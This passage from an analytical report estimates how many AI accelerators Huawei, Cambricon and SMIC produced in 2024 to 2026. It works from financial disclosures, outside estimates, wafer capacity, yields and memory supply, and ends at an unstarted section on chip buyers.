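Some large internet groups design accelerators for their own data centres. Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head, and Baidu has Kunlunxin, which began as its in-house chip team. Both groups run cloud businesses that can use the chips directly, so a chip may go from the packaging plant to a data centre without any outside customer buying it.

Hygon makes nearly all its money from outside customers, but its companies also sell chips and services to each other. Its parent company and main subsidiaries together recorded 26.1 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, while the group's revenue was 14.4 billion. The other 11.7 billion came from these internal sales, which the group's accounts cancel out. An analyst who added up the subsidiaries' revenue would have counted many chips twice.

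If a group keeps some of its chips, dividing its chip revenue by the price instead gives too low a count. Suppose a chip subsidiary transfers 70,000 accelerators to the group's cloud business and sells 30,000 to outside customers, all at 50,000 yuan each. The subsidiary's own accounts show revenue of 5 billion yuan. The group's accounts exclude the internal transfers, so they show chip revenue of only 1.5 billion yuan, which implies 30,000 accelerators instead of 100,000.

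The group's accounts include the 70,000 chips in property and equipment, at a cost of 1.4 billion yuan. That category also covers buildings, networks and servers from other suppliers, so an analyst can't separate out the chips. When the cloud business rents out their computing power, the group records the income as cloud revenue. That revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips because it depends on how long and how heavily customers use them, and the same chip can bring in money for years.

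Some groups report the results of each business segment, including sales to other segments. These figures could reveal the value of internal chip transfers if the chip business were a separate segment. When a group includes its chip designer in its cloud segment, the transfers take place within that segment and so don't appear as sales between segments.

A separate listing for the chip business would help much more, so Kunlunxin's application to list in Hong Kong is important for this kind of count. If listed, Kunlunxin would publish its own accounts, which would include sales to Baidu as revenue. Hong Kong also requires a listed company to set and publish yearly limits on continuing sales to its controlling shareholder. An analyst could then see roughly how much Kunlunxin planned to sell to Baidu, as well as how much it had sold.

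The figures would be in yuan, and converting them into numbers of chips would be harder than for sales to unrelated customers. A parent and its subsidiary can agree on a price that no outside customer would pay, so dividing by the market price could give the wrong number of chips. Examiners can address this by asking for quantities and prices, as they did with Hygon, which had to give both for its DCU sales to Company A to show that it wasn't favouring a related buyer. If they asked Kunlunxin the same question, its answer would include the number of chips it sells to Baidu.

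As long as T-Head remains an ordinary subsidiary, Alibaba's accounts won't provide anything similar. Estimates of its chips have to rely on what Alibaba chooses to announce or on market researchers. An announced total may cover several years and more than one generation of chip, or include chips sold to outside customers that an analyst has already counted elsewhere. It may also refer to chips made rather than installed. An inspector with access to the company could avoid these problems by checking T-Head's orders to its foundry against the cloud business's equipment register, which would list the chips whether or not anyone had paid for them.

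## Huawei: an annual report without an Ascend figure

Huawei reports its accelerator sales within a segment that also includes mobile networks, optical equipment and data storage. The company's total revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan (Zhang, 2026, *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*). Its annual report gives the number of car components shipped (38 million) and Ascend developers (4 million), but not the number of Ascend chips sold. Estimates of the number of chips therefore come from outsiders, and the highest for 2025 is four times the lowest.

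### A voluntary report and its auditor

A committee of Huawei's trade union controls the company, and employees hold shares through the union. Because those shares aren't listed, Huawei doesn't have to publish a production and sales table or disclose what percentage of its sales goes to its five largest customers, and no stock exchange can send it an inquiry letter.

Huawei probably publishes an annual report for groups that want to check its finances but don't need to know how many Ascend chips it sold. Representatives of the employee shareholders review the yearly profit distribution. Lenders, whom Huawei owed 239.3 billion yuan at the end of 2025, want to know that it can repay them. Telecoms operators also have reason to check the finances of a supplier whose equipment they will use for years.

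KPMG Huazhen, KPMG's firm in mainland China, audited Huawei's full 2025 accounts and gave them a clean opinion on 27 March 2026. Huawei's *2025 Annual Report* contains only a summary of those accounts. KPMG confirmed that the summary was consistent with the full accounts, but warned that it left out some disclosures required by international standards and was no substitute for the full accounts. Huawei therefore slightly overstated the audit when it said in its press release that KPMG had independently audited all the financial statements in the report. The arrangement was the same in Huawei's *Annual Report 2024*.

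Huawei's total revenue figure is therefore about as reliable as a listed company's. The full accounts might contain more detail on inventories or transactions within the group, but the standards wouldn't require a separate figure for one line of chips.

### Where Ascend revenue appears

Huawei divides its revenue into five named segments and a remainder. The last column of the table below shows where data-centre accelerators should appear, based on the segment descriptions in the 2024 report.

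| Segment | 2024 (billion yuan) | 2025 (billion yuan) | Change | Ascend revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT infrastructure | 365.4 | 375.0 | +2.6% | Chips, servers and systems sold to outside customers |
| Consumer | 339.0 | 344.5 | +1.6% | None expected |
| Cloud computing | 33.3 | 32.2 | −3.5% | Fees for using Ascends in Huawei's data centres |
| Digital power | 68.6 | 77.3 | +12.7% | None expected |
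| Intelligent automotive | 26.2 | 45.0 | +72.1% | None expected |
| Other | 29.6 | 7.0 | −76.4% | Unknown |

ICT infrastructure covers two industries, which Huawei calls connectivity and computing. When a customer rents an Ascend server through Huawei Cloud instead of buying it, Huawei books the money as cloud revenue, either over the life of the contract or as the customer uses the service.

A footnote to the segment table gives 2025 cloud revenue as 72.1 billion yuan including sales to other Huawei segments, so 39.9 billion came from within the company. Some of that may have paid for Ascend computing power that Huawei's own engineers used to train models, but it also covers ordinary storage and software. The table has no similar footnote for ICT infrastructure. One would be more useful, since it might include the chips that this segment supplies to the cloud business.

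### What growth and inventories can show

Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, wrote that the computing business kept growing fast in 2025. But revenue for the whole ICT segment rose by only 9.6 billion yuan, so the rest of the segment must have grown slowly or shrunk.

The segment's growth can't show how many more Ascend chips Huawei sold than in 2024, because falling sales of other equipment would hide a rise in Ascend sales. If the whole increase of 9.6 billion yuan came from Ascend, it would pay for 146,000 more chips at about 65,500 yuan each, a price derived below from an estimate of Ascend revenue. The same calculation with Huawei's revenue in China, which rose by just under 1 billion yuan, gives about 15,000. The main outside estimates suggest an increase of 300,000 to 350,000.

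Huawei's inventory figure is no more helpful, because it also covers phones, base stations and car parts. The company reports inventories and certain contract costs as a single item, worth 195.0 billion yuan at the end of 2025. For Cambricon, the value of finished goods implied that the warehouse held at most about 13,400 new accelerators. For Huawei, the same method gives a limit of nearly 3 million.

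Changes in Huawei's inventories don't reveal its stockpile of foreign parts either. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory across 2024 and 2025 and used much of the stock in its 2025 chips. Inventories grew more slowly than revenue in 2024 (15.9 per cent against 22.4 per cent) and faster in 2025 (8.9 per cent against 2.2 per cent), the opposite of what one would expect from that account. This isn't evidence against the stockpile, which was probably too small to affect total inventories much. A supplier or intermediary may also have held some of the parts, in which case they wouldn't appear in Huawei's accounts.

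Customers' advance payments, recorded as contract liabilities, rose by 19.4 billion yuan in 2025, enough to pay for about 295,000 Ascends at the same price. But the increase could have come from phone distributors, because Huawei's consumer business commonly receives full payment in advance.

Ascend chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres should count as property, plant and equipment, a category worth 189.6 billion yuan in total at the end of 2025. Huawei depreciates electronic equipment over two to five years, so a chip can lose nearly all its value in the accounts while it is still running. Even a separate figure for computing equipment would therefore be a poor guide to the number of working chips.

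### The outside estimates

Epoch AI collected estimates for 2024 and 2025 from the *Financial Times*, the Chinese business site 36Kr, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg, SemiAnalysis and the US Commerce Department. SemiAnalysis gives more detail than the others, and its latest figures for those years are in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). The Japanese bank Mizuho has also estimated the 2025 total. For 2026, Epoch AI cites reports by *Tom's Hardware* and the *Wall Street Journal* alongside its own model.

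| Year | Source | Number | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Financial Times* | 200,000 | 910B only | Press report |
| 2024 | 36Kr | about 400,000 | 910B shipments | Press report |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | 910B only | Analysts' estimate |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | All Ascends, mostly 910B | Supply-chain research |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | about 450,000 | 400,000 910B and 50,000 910C | Synthesis of other estimates |
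| 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 | All Ascends, but scope unclear | Official estimate |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910C only | Press report |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 each of 910B and 910C | Analysts' estimate |
| 2025 | Mizuho | 700,000 | Ascends | Analysts' estimate |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C | Supply-chain research |
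| 2025 | Epoch AI | about 800,000 | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C | Synthesis of other estimates |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | about 600,000 | 910C only | Huawei's reported plan in 2025 |
| 2026 | *Tom's Hardware* | 750,000 | 950PR only | Huawei's reported plan |
| 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* | 1.5 million | All Ascends | Huawei's reported expectation |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All Ascends | Model of memory supply |

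The estimates disagree partly because they don't all count the same chips. Bloomberg's 300,000 for 2025 leaves out the 910B, so it is much closer to Bernstein's 350,000 for the 910C than to Bernstein's total of 700,000. Patel and colleagues published their figures in September 2025, so almost four months of their 2025 figure is forecast.

### Two dies in one chip

The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so the number of dies depends on the mix of models. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs would mean 600,000 dies.

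SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 is 15 per cent higher than Bernstein's in chips but 39 per cent higher in dies, because SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei made many more 910Cs. Bernstein's 700,000 chips would need 1.05 million dies, while SemiAnalysis's 805,000 would need about 1.46 million.

The gap in computing power is just as wide. Epoch AI rates a 910B at about 0.35 of an H100 and a 910C at about 0.77. At those rates, Bernstein's estimate comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000. A reliable split between the 910B and 910C would improve estimates of China's computing capacity more than a more precise total would.

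### Made, sold or kept

Estimates also differ in whether they count chips Huawei made or chips it shipped. Patel and colleagues give the 2024 figure as Huawei's production but describe the chips as "shipped". The distinction matters when output is growing quickly. If Huawei made 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, at a steady rate within each year, and delivered each chip three months after finishing it, it would have shipped about 730,000 in 2025. That is close to the estimates of Bernstein and Mizuho, so a delay could explain most of the gap, though there is no evidence that it does.

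Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud make the comparison even harder. They count as production but not as sales, and they may count as shipments if an analyst tracks deliveries to data centres. Huawei says more than 1,800 customers were using its cloud service for AI clusters at the end of 2025, but it doesn't say how many chips serve them. A customer could be renting eight chips or several thousand.

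Production is a better starting point than sales for estimating China's national stock, because the stock includes chips kept in-house or unsold. Exports would have to be subtracted. An estimate based on sales would need a separate figure for chips kept in-house, which Huawei doesn't disclose.

### The dies from TSMC

Many of the Ascends in these estimates contain dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies, in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. They thought that Huawei would have made far fewer Ascends in 2024 and 2025 without it.

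The best evidence that the stock existed is the teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and foreign memory, from Samsung or SK Hynix. But a teardown can't show how many other chips contain the same parts, and the figure of 2.9 million comes from SemiAnalysis alone.

The design of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, is also consistent with the company running out of foreign dies. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because the 950 depends much more on SMIC, which has more trouble making large dies without defects.

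On SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascend chips made in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies. If all of these had come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, about 900,000 would have been left at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would need 860,000 dies. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI based its figure on the remaining memory, SMIC also made some of the dies, and packaging ruins others. But it suggests that the estimates of the die stock and of chip production are compatible.

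Unused dies don't belong in a count of accelerators, but an inspector would still want to know about them, because a country can use them to make more accelerators without any new output from its foundries.

### The American figure

The US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascends for 2025 is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Its total would then exclude chips with TSMC dies, and both estimates could be right. If SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 chips, the other 600,000 or so would have needed at most 1.2 million TSMC dies, well within the reported stock.

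Taken literally, though, "entirely within China" is too strict. China made very little high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so hardly any Ascends could have been fully domestic. The figure makes more sense as a count of chips with SMIC dies and memory from anywhere.

Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure on different grounds, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its advanced capacity. But this shows only what SMIC could have made if it had chosen to, and they acknowledge that a memory shortage held production down. Their figures for what Huawei could have produced without that shortage are inconsistent. In one passage they give 1.175 million chips for 2025, but in another they have SMIC making enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

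The scope of the official figure also matters for policy, because an estimate of domestic manufacturing helps show how well export controls on chipmaking equipment are working. If SemiAnalysis is right, such an estimate would leave out most of the Ascends that Huawei made in 2025 and so understate the number of chips available to Chinese companies.

### Checking the price

Huawei's AI chip revenue is reported at about $7.5 billion for 2025 and $12 billion for 2026, but neither figure comes from its published accounts. At the exchange rate in Huawei's report, the 2025 figure is 52.4 billion yuan, or 14 per cent of ICT infrastructure revenue, so it would easily fit within that segment.

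Dividing $7.5 billion by 800,000 chips gives about $9,400 each, or 65,500 yuan. That looks low compared with competing chips. Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon's Siyuan 590 sold for an average of about $8,500 in 2025. The average Ascend would have cost only 10 per cent more, although its rated computing power was two to two and a half times as high. At Cambricon's price per H100-equivalent, Huawei's revenue from its 2025 Ascend chips would have been about $17 billion.

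The price of Nvidia's H20 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI puts it at $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. Even the 910B has more than twice the H20's rated processing performance, according to a Bernstein report that Epoch AI cites, and the 910C is faster than the 910B. A lower price for the Ascend is still plausible, because Nvidia's software is better and large customers may have negotiated discounts.

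If Huawei actually charged more, $7.5 billion would represent fewer chips:

| Average price | Chips sold for $7.5 billion | Missing from a total of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $9,375 | 800,000 | None |
| $12,000 | 625,000 | 175,000 |
| $15,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| $20,000 | 375,000 | 425,000 |

The missing chips could be in Huawei's own data centres, in its warehouses or on their way to customers, and in each case they would count towards China's stock. Or Huawei may never have made them, in which case the production estimate is too high. The revenue figure could also be too low. A price check can show that the production and revenue figures are inconsistent, but only delivery records or a count of Huawei's own equipment could show which explanation is right.

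The check also depends on whether the $7.5 billion in revenue includes complete servers. If it does, the price of each chip alone would be below $9,400 and the mismatch would be larger.

For 2026, $12 billion divided by 1.5 million chips gives an average of $8,000 each. A fall in the average price would make sense, since half of the chips would be 950PRs, which have cheaper memory. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, the version with faster memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs, which would bring in $6.4 billion and leave $5.6 billion for the other 1.18 million chips, or about $4,700 each.

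Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so much of its revenue may not arrive until 2027. Leaving out the 950DT gives about $10,200 for each of the other chips, slightly more than the 2025 average. The 950DT may also cost much less than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

Huawei's next annual report will provide a weak test of the $12 billion forecast. A $4.5 billion increase in Ascend revenue would by itself raise ICT infrastructure revenue by about 8 per cent. If the segment grows much less than that in 2026, either its other businesses shrank or the forecast was too high.

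### Epoch AI's choice

Epoch AI settled on about 450,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025. The 2024 figure was fairly easy to choose because 36Kr, Bernstein and SemiAnalysis all put the number of 910Bs between 400,000 and 450,000, and only the *Financial Times* was an outlier. For 2025, the estimates of the number of 910Cs differed widely. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's higher figure because SemiAnalysis had published much more detail and knew the semiconductor industry well, whereas Epoch AI had seen the other estimates only in media reports.

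Those are reasonable grounds, but they leave the 2025 figure heavily dependent on one firm, so Epoch AI's 800,000 doesn't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, also seems too narrow, because it excludes the roughly 390,000 implied by Bernstein's estimate.

SemiAnalysis researched Huawei's supply chain in detail, but its forecast for 2026 missed an important change. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends that year without more foreign memory, and only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese memory. They didn't allow for the 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Their estimate for 2025 is less likely to contain this kind of error, because Huawei was already making the chips when they published it.

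Epoch AI's own figure for 2026 has more independent support. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could supply and got a total of 1.5 million, which the *Wall Street Journal* also reported as Huawei's expectation. However, half of Epoch AI's total is the reported plan for 750,000 950PRs, so the two figures may partly reflect the same information from Huawei. Both are also forecasts for a year that isn't over.

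Epoch AI's estimates come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2024, 530,000 in 2025 and 880,000 in 2026. The number of chips would grow by 88 per cent in 2026 but their total computing power by 66 per cent, because the average chip would be slightly weaker than in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.25 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025, about nine times its estimate for Cambricon. Bernstein's figures add up to 1.15 million and SemiAnalysis's to 1.31 million. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covered every Ascend made in 2025, the two-year total would be only about 650,000. The evidence for the TSMC dies makes that unlikely, but Huawei's published accounts don't rule it out.

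## SMIC's accounts and the limit they set on production

The estimates so far start with the companies that design and sell the chips. Another approach is to start with SMIC, the foundry that Huawei and Cambricon mainly use. SMIC publishes audited figures for its total output, but accelerators are a small part of that, and SMIC doesn't report them separately.

### What SMIC reports

SMIC reports its revenue, wafers shipped, capacity and utilisation (the share of capacity in use), and breaks down its wafer sales by region, end use and wafer size. The annual figures below come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026), and the unaudited third-quarter 2026 figures come from Ifeng's *SMIC's Third-Quarter Revenue and Gross Margin Beat Guidance* (2026).

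| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion dollars) | 8.03 | 9.33 | 3.19 |
| Wafers shipped (million, 8-inch equivalent) | 8.02 | 9.70 | 3.03 |
| Utilisation | 85.5% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Spending on plant and equipment (billion dollars) | 7.66 | 8.40 | 1.09 |
| Share of sales from China | 85% | 85% | 90.8% |
| Share from 12-inch wafers | 77% | 77% | 78.9% |
| Smartphones | 28% | 23% | 14.3% |
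| Computers and tablets | 16% | 15% | 18.3% |
| Consumer electronics | 38% | 43% | 40.6% |
| Connected devices and wearables | 10% | 8% | 7.5% |
| Industrial and automotive | 8% | 11% | 19.3% |

SMIC's capacity passed a million wafers a month in 2025 and reached 1.117 million in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC reports these figures in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25. Advanced chips use 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers, and the latest figure is equivalent to about 496,000 of those a month.

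Accelerators take up very little of this total. If each 12-inch wafer yielded 40 good Ascend dies, a million dies would need 25,000 wafers, or about 0.6 per cent of what SMIC shipped in 2025. Small discrepancies in SMIC's figures can be larger than that. Its capacity and utilisation imply that it made about 3.23 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026, but it shipped only 3.03 million. The difference equals about 87,000 12-inch wafers, enough for some 3.5 million Ascend dies. SMIC probably put many of them into inventory, which grew by $465 million.

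The breakdown by end use doesn't help much either, because it has no category for data centres. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand for AI-related chips had pushed revenue above the company's forecast. However, the examples Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 Net Profit More Than Doubles as Domestic Chip Substitution Accelerates* were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which typically manage power. The higher revenue therefore doesn't show that accelerator production rose.

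### The line SMIC stopped publishing

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process with a nominal size in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. SMIC used to report its revenue by generation. According to the trade publication DIGITIMES, it stopped reporting a separate revenue share for FinFET, the transistor design it uses at 14 nanometres and below, in the second quarter of 2020. It dropped the whole breakdown from its first-quarter 2022 results onward. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* reports that SMIC had merged its 14-nanometre revenue with the 28-nanometre line before it removed the 14-nanometre process from its website.

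SMIC's descriptions of its technology became vaguer over the same period. In its results for the second quarter of 2022, SMIC still said it offered processes from "0.35 micron to 14 nanometer". In its *2022 Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, the range ended at "FinFET". The 2025 annual report mentions only 8-inch and 12-inch wafers, and none of the seven research projects it lists is more advanced than 28 nanometres. American sanctions are the likely reason, as SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020.

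TSMC still publishes revenue by generation, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses it to estimate wafer output. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing this by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer gives about 400,000 wafers, 4 per cent more than SemiAnalysis's estimate. In the other three quarters of 2025, the two estimates differed by between 6 and 13 per cent. Analysts can't do the same calculation for SMIC because it doesn't publish revenue by generation.

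SMIC's average price per wafer can't replace the missing line. It fell by about 3 per cent in 2025, to $907 per 8-inch equivalent, and had risen to $1,008 by the third quarter of 2026. A shift toward more advanced chips could have caused the rise, but so could other changes in the product mix.

The notes on partly owned subsidiaries are more useful, because international accounting standards require summary figures for any subsidiary in which outside shareholders have a material stake. SMIC set up one such subsidiary, SMSC, to make FinFET chips in Shanghai, and raised more capital for it in 2025. SMSC's revenue would give an upper bound on what its factories earned from accelerators, but it would also include revenue from phone chips.

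### From wafers to accelerators

Without a revenue figure, an analyst has to build the estimate from physical quantities:

accelerators = wafer starts × share for accelerators × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. They called these figures conservative. The two figures are about a tenth and an eighth of SMIC's total capacity.

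SMIC's revenue gives a rough check on that estimate. At 45,000 wafers a month, the advanced lines would process 540,000 a year. If SMIC charged an illustrative $10,000 for each, those wafers would bring in $5.4 billion, or 61 per cent of its 2025 wafer revenue. Its other wafers would then have sold for only about $400 per 8-inch equivalent on average. SMIC may charge less than $10,000 for advanced wafers, and it can't have run at the year-end rate all year, but the low average could also mean that the capacity estimate is too high.

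SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and press estimates vary widely:

| Date | Publication | Chip | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters | Ascend 910C | about 20% |
| November 2024 | Reuters | Ascend 910B | about 50% |
| February 2025 | *Financial Times* | Huawei's latest AI chips | nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | Siyuan 590 and 690 | about 20% |

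Reuters's two figures are hard to reconcile, because the 910B and 910C can use the same die. The lower figure may refer to finished packages. If half of the dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing them first, only a quarter of the 910Cs would work. The formula should use the die yield, with any packaging losses deducted separately.

Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields poor, but they also argue that a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies, which assumes that yields aren't extremely low. If they mean dies per year, the yield must be at least 19 per cent if advanced capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, or 26 per cent if it is 45,000. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies a month, which must be a slip, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million.

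The share of advanced capacity used for accelerators is even less certain. Patel and colleagues say it was relatively low in 2025, and their baseline forecast is that Ascend gets at most 20,000 wafers a month, or 44 per cent of capacity at the end of that year. The table below uses shares of 10 and 40 per cent and yields of 20 and 50 per cent. It assumes 80 dies per wafer, two dies per chip (as in the 910C), full production lines all year and no packaging losses.

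| Share for accelerators | Yield | Accelerators a year at 45,000 wafers a month | At 60,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 432,000 | 576,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.08 million | 1.44 million |
| 40% | 20% | 1.73 million | 2.30 million |
| 40% | 50% | 4.32 million | 5.76 million |

In the lowest case, 54,000 of the 540,000 wafers are used for accelerators. Those wafers have room for 4.32 million dies, of which 864,000 work, enough for 432,000 chips.

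The highest figure is more than 13 times the lowest. The share accounts for a factor of four, the yield for a factor of 2.5 and the capacity for only 1.3. Better information on how SMIC divides its advanced lines among customers would therefore narrow the range more than a better estimate of its capacity would.

The number of chips per wafer also depends heavily on die size. Huawei's Ascend 950, like the 910C, uses two dies per chip, but its dies are smaller, and about 140 fit on a wafer. A larger share of them should also work because, as Epoch AI notes, yield falls exponentially with die area if defects are spread evenly. On that basis, if 40 per cent of 910C dies work, about 58 per cent of 950 dies would work on the same process. Each wafer would then supply about 40 Ascend 950s instead of 16 Ascend 910Cs. Each 950 is less powerful, so computing power per wafer would rise by only about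 two-thirds.

Timing affects estimates for a single year. Based on the American designers' chips, Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. If Chinese chips take as long, most wafers that SMIC finishes after late October go into accelerators sold the next year. If 60,000 is the rate for the end of 2026, the year's average would be closer to 52,500.

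### Phone chips and memory

These figures are ceilings because SMIC can use the same lines for other products. Patel and colleagues say phone processors made better business sense than Ascend dies in 2025 because they are smaller and yield better. Other Chinese companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, have their phone chips made at TSMC, which eases competition for SMIC's capacity. Huawei could free more capacity by making fewer phones.

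SMIC's smartphone revenue fell by about 10 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly $440 million. This could mean that SMIC moved advanced lines from phone processors to accelerators. But the smartphone figure also includes radio and power chips, which SMIC makes on older lines.

High-bandwidth memory may run out before SMIC's capacity does. Before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and say that Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026:

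| Source of Huawei's HBM in 2026 | Ascend chips it could supply |
|---|---|
| Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 750,000 |

Huawei plans to make another 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, so HBM doesn't limit its whole output.

The limit looks tighter for chip makers other than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which amounts to a tenth of CXMT's output. The remaining quarter of CXMT's output would supply only about 70,000 chips if each used as much memory as the chips Huawei makes with domestic HBM. Cambricon alone probably sold more than twice that many in the first nine months of 2026. Unless Huawei's share is smaller than Epoch AI assumes, Cambricon must have had its own stock of memory or another source.

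Making the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would leave most of SMIC's advanced capacity free. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 26,000 wafers at a yield of 58 per cent. If Huawei's stock of TSMC dies had run out and SMIC also had to supply the 430,000 910Cs, those would need another 27,000 wafers at a yield of 40 per cent. Together these are about 8 per cent of the 630,000 wafers that SMIC could process in a year at the average rate of 52,500 a month. Even if both the capacity and the yields were half as high, Huawei would need only about a third of the advanced lines. On these estimates, the supply of memory limits Huawei's production more than SMIC's capacity does.

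That could change as Chinese memory makers expand. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. How SMIC divides its advanced lines between phones and accelerators would then matter more.

### Factories outside SMIC's accounts

SMIC's capacity limits only its own production, so China's total could be higher. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates new factories staffed by its own employees. They cite reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026, although when they wrote in September 2025, SMIC still made all the high-volume chips that Huawei had made in China. SMIC's figures would not include any wafers from the new factories, and an unlisted owner wouldn't have to publish how many it produced.

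Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, nearly as much as the $7.66 billion SMIC spent on all its plant and equipment. Equipment spending doesn't show how many wafers a factory produces, since new production lines can take years to reach good yields. But an inspector who visited only SMIC's sites could miss a growing part of China's production.

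SMIC may also have a stake in factories that its capacity figures leave out. In the third quarter of 2026, it invested $1.31 billion in associates (companies it influences but doesn't control), up from $958 million the quarter before and more than it spent on its own plant and equipment. Ifeng notes that the results announcement didn't identify the recipients. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, so the money may not have gone into factories. If it did, SMIC wouldn't include those factories' wafers in its own output, because it counts only the factories it controls.

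### Cambricon's purchases and SMIC's sales

An analyst can try to match the purchases in Cambricon's accounts with the sales in SMIC's. In 2025, Cambricon bought 4.198 billion yuan of goods and services, 55 per cent of its total purchases, from one supplier it does not name. Cambricon says its suppliers include foundries, packaging plants, server makers and companies that license chip designs.

Cambricon's other figures suggest that its largest supplier is a foundry. The top five suppliers provided 5.707 billion yuan of goods and services, of which the largest provided about 4.2 billion and the fourth and fifth about 318 million each. That leaves 873 million for the second and third together. The third provided at least as much as the fourth, so the second provided at most about 555 million, and the largest provided at least 7.5 times as much as the second. Direct materials made up half of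 Cambricon's cost of sales and packaging and testing only 12 per cent, so the largest supplier is probably not a packaging plant. A memory supplier, or a trading company that buys several kinds of parts, is harder to rule out.

SMIC is easily large enough to be this supplier. Cambricon's purchases were worth about $583 million, or 6 per cent of SMIC's revenue in 2025, at an exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. That rate comes from comparing SMIC's revenue in yuan, as given in *A Profit of 2.85 Billion Yuan* (Wen, 2026), with its dollar accounts. Cambricon's prepayments were about the same at the start and end of the year, so timing differences shouldn't distort the comparison much.

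The comparison shows only that a match is possible. International standards require a company to disclose a customer's share separately only if it reaches 10 per cent of revenue, and Cambricon's would fall below that. If SMIC reported that its largest customer accounted for less than 6 per cent of sales, Cambricon couldn't have bought this much from it directly. A larger share would prove little, since the largest customer could be another company. Cambricon could also buy SMIC's wafers through an agent, in which case SMIC would record the agent as its customer.

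SMIC's breakdown of revenue by end use is another weak check. Revenue from wafers for computers and tablets grew by only about $0.1 billion in 2025. If SMIC was the supplier and most of Cambricon's $583 million was new business that year, SMIC probably booked much of it in another category, such as consumer electronics, where revenue grew by about $0.9 billion.

Even if the match were confirmed, estimating the number of chips would require a wafer price. At an illustrative $5,000 to $15,000 a wafer, $583 million would buy between 39,000 and 117,000 wafers, or 7 to 22 per cent of a year's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month. Cambricon may also have left many of the wafers in stock, since raw materials made up most of the increase in its inventory in 2025.

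An inspector with access to both companies' invoices could replace these assumptions with the number of wafers delivered. Adding up SMIC's deliveries to every accelerator designer would also give the share of its advanced lines that went to accelerators, the most uncertain input in the formula. Test records from SMIC or the packaging plants would show how many of the dies worked.

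## Who bought the chips, and what is known of state customers

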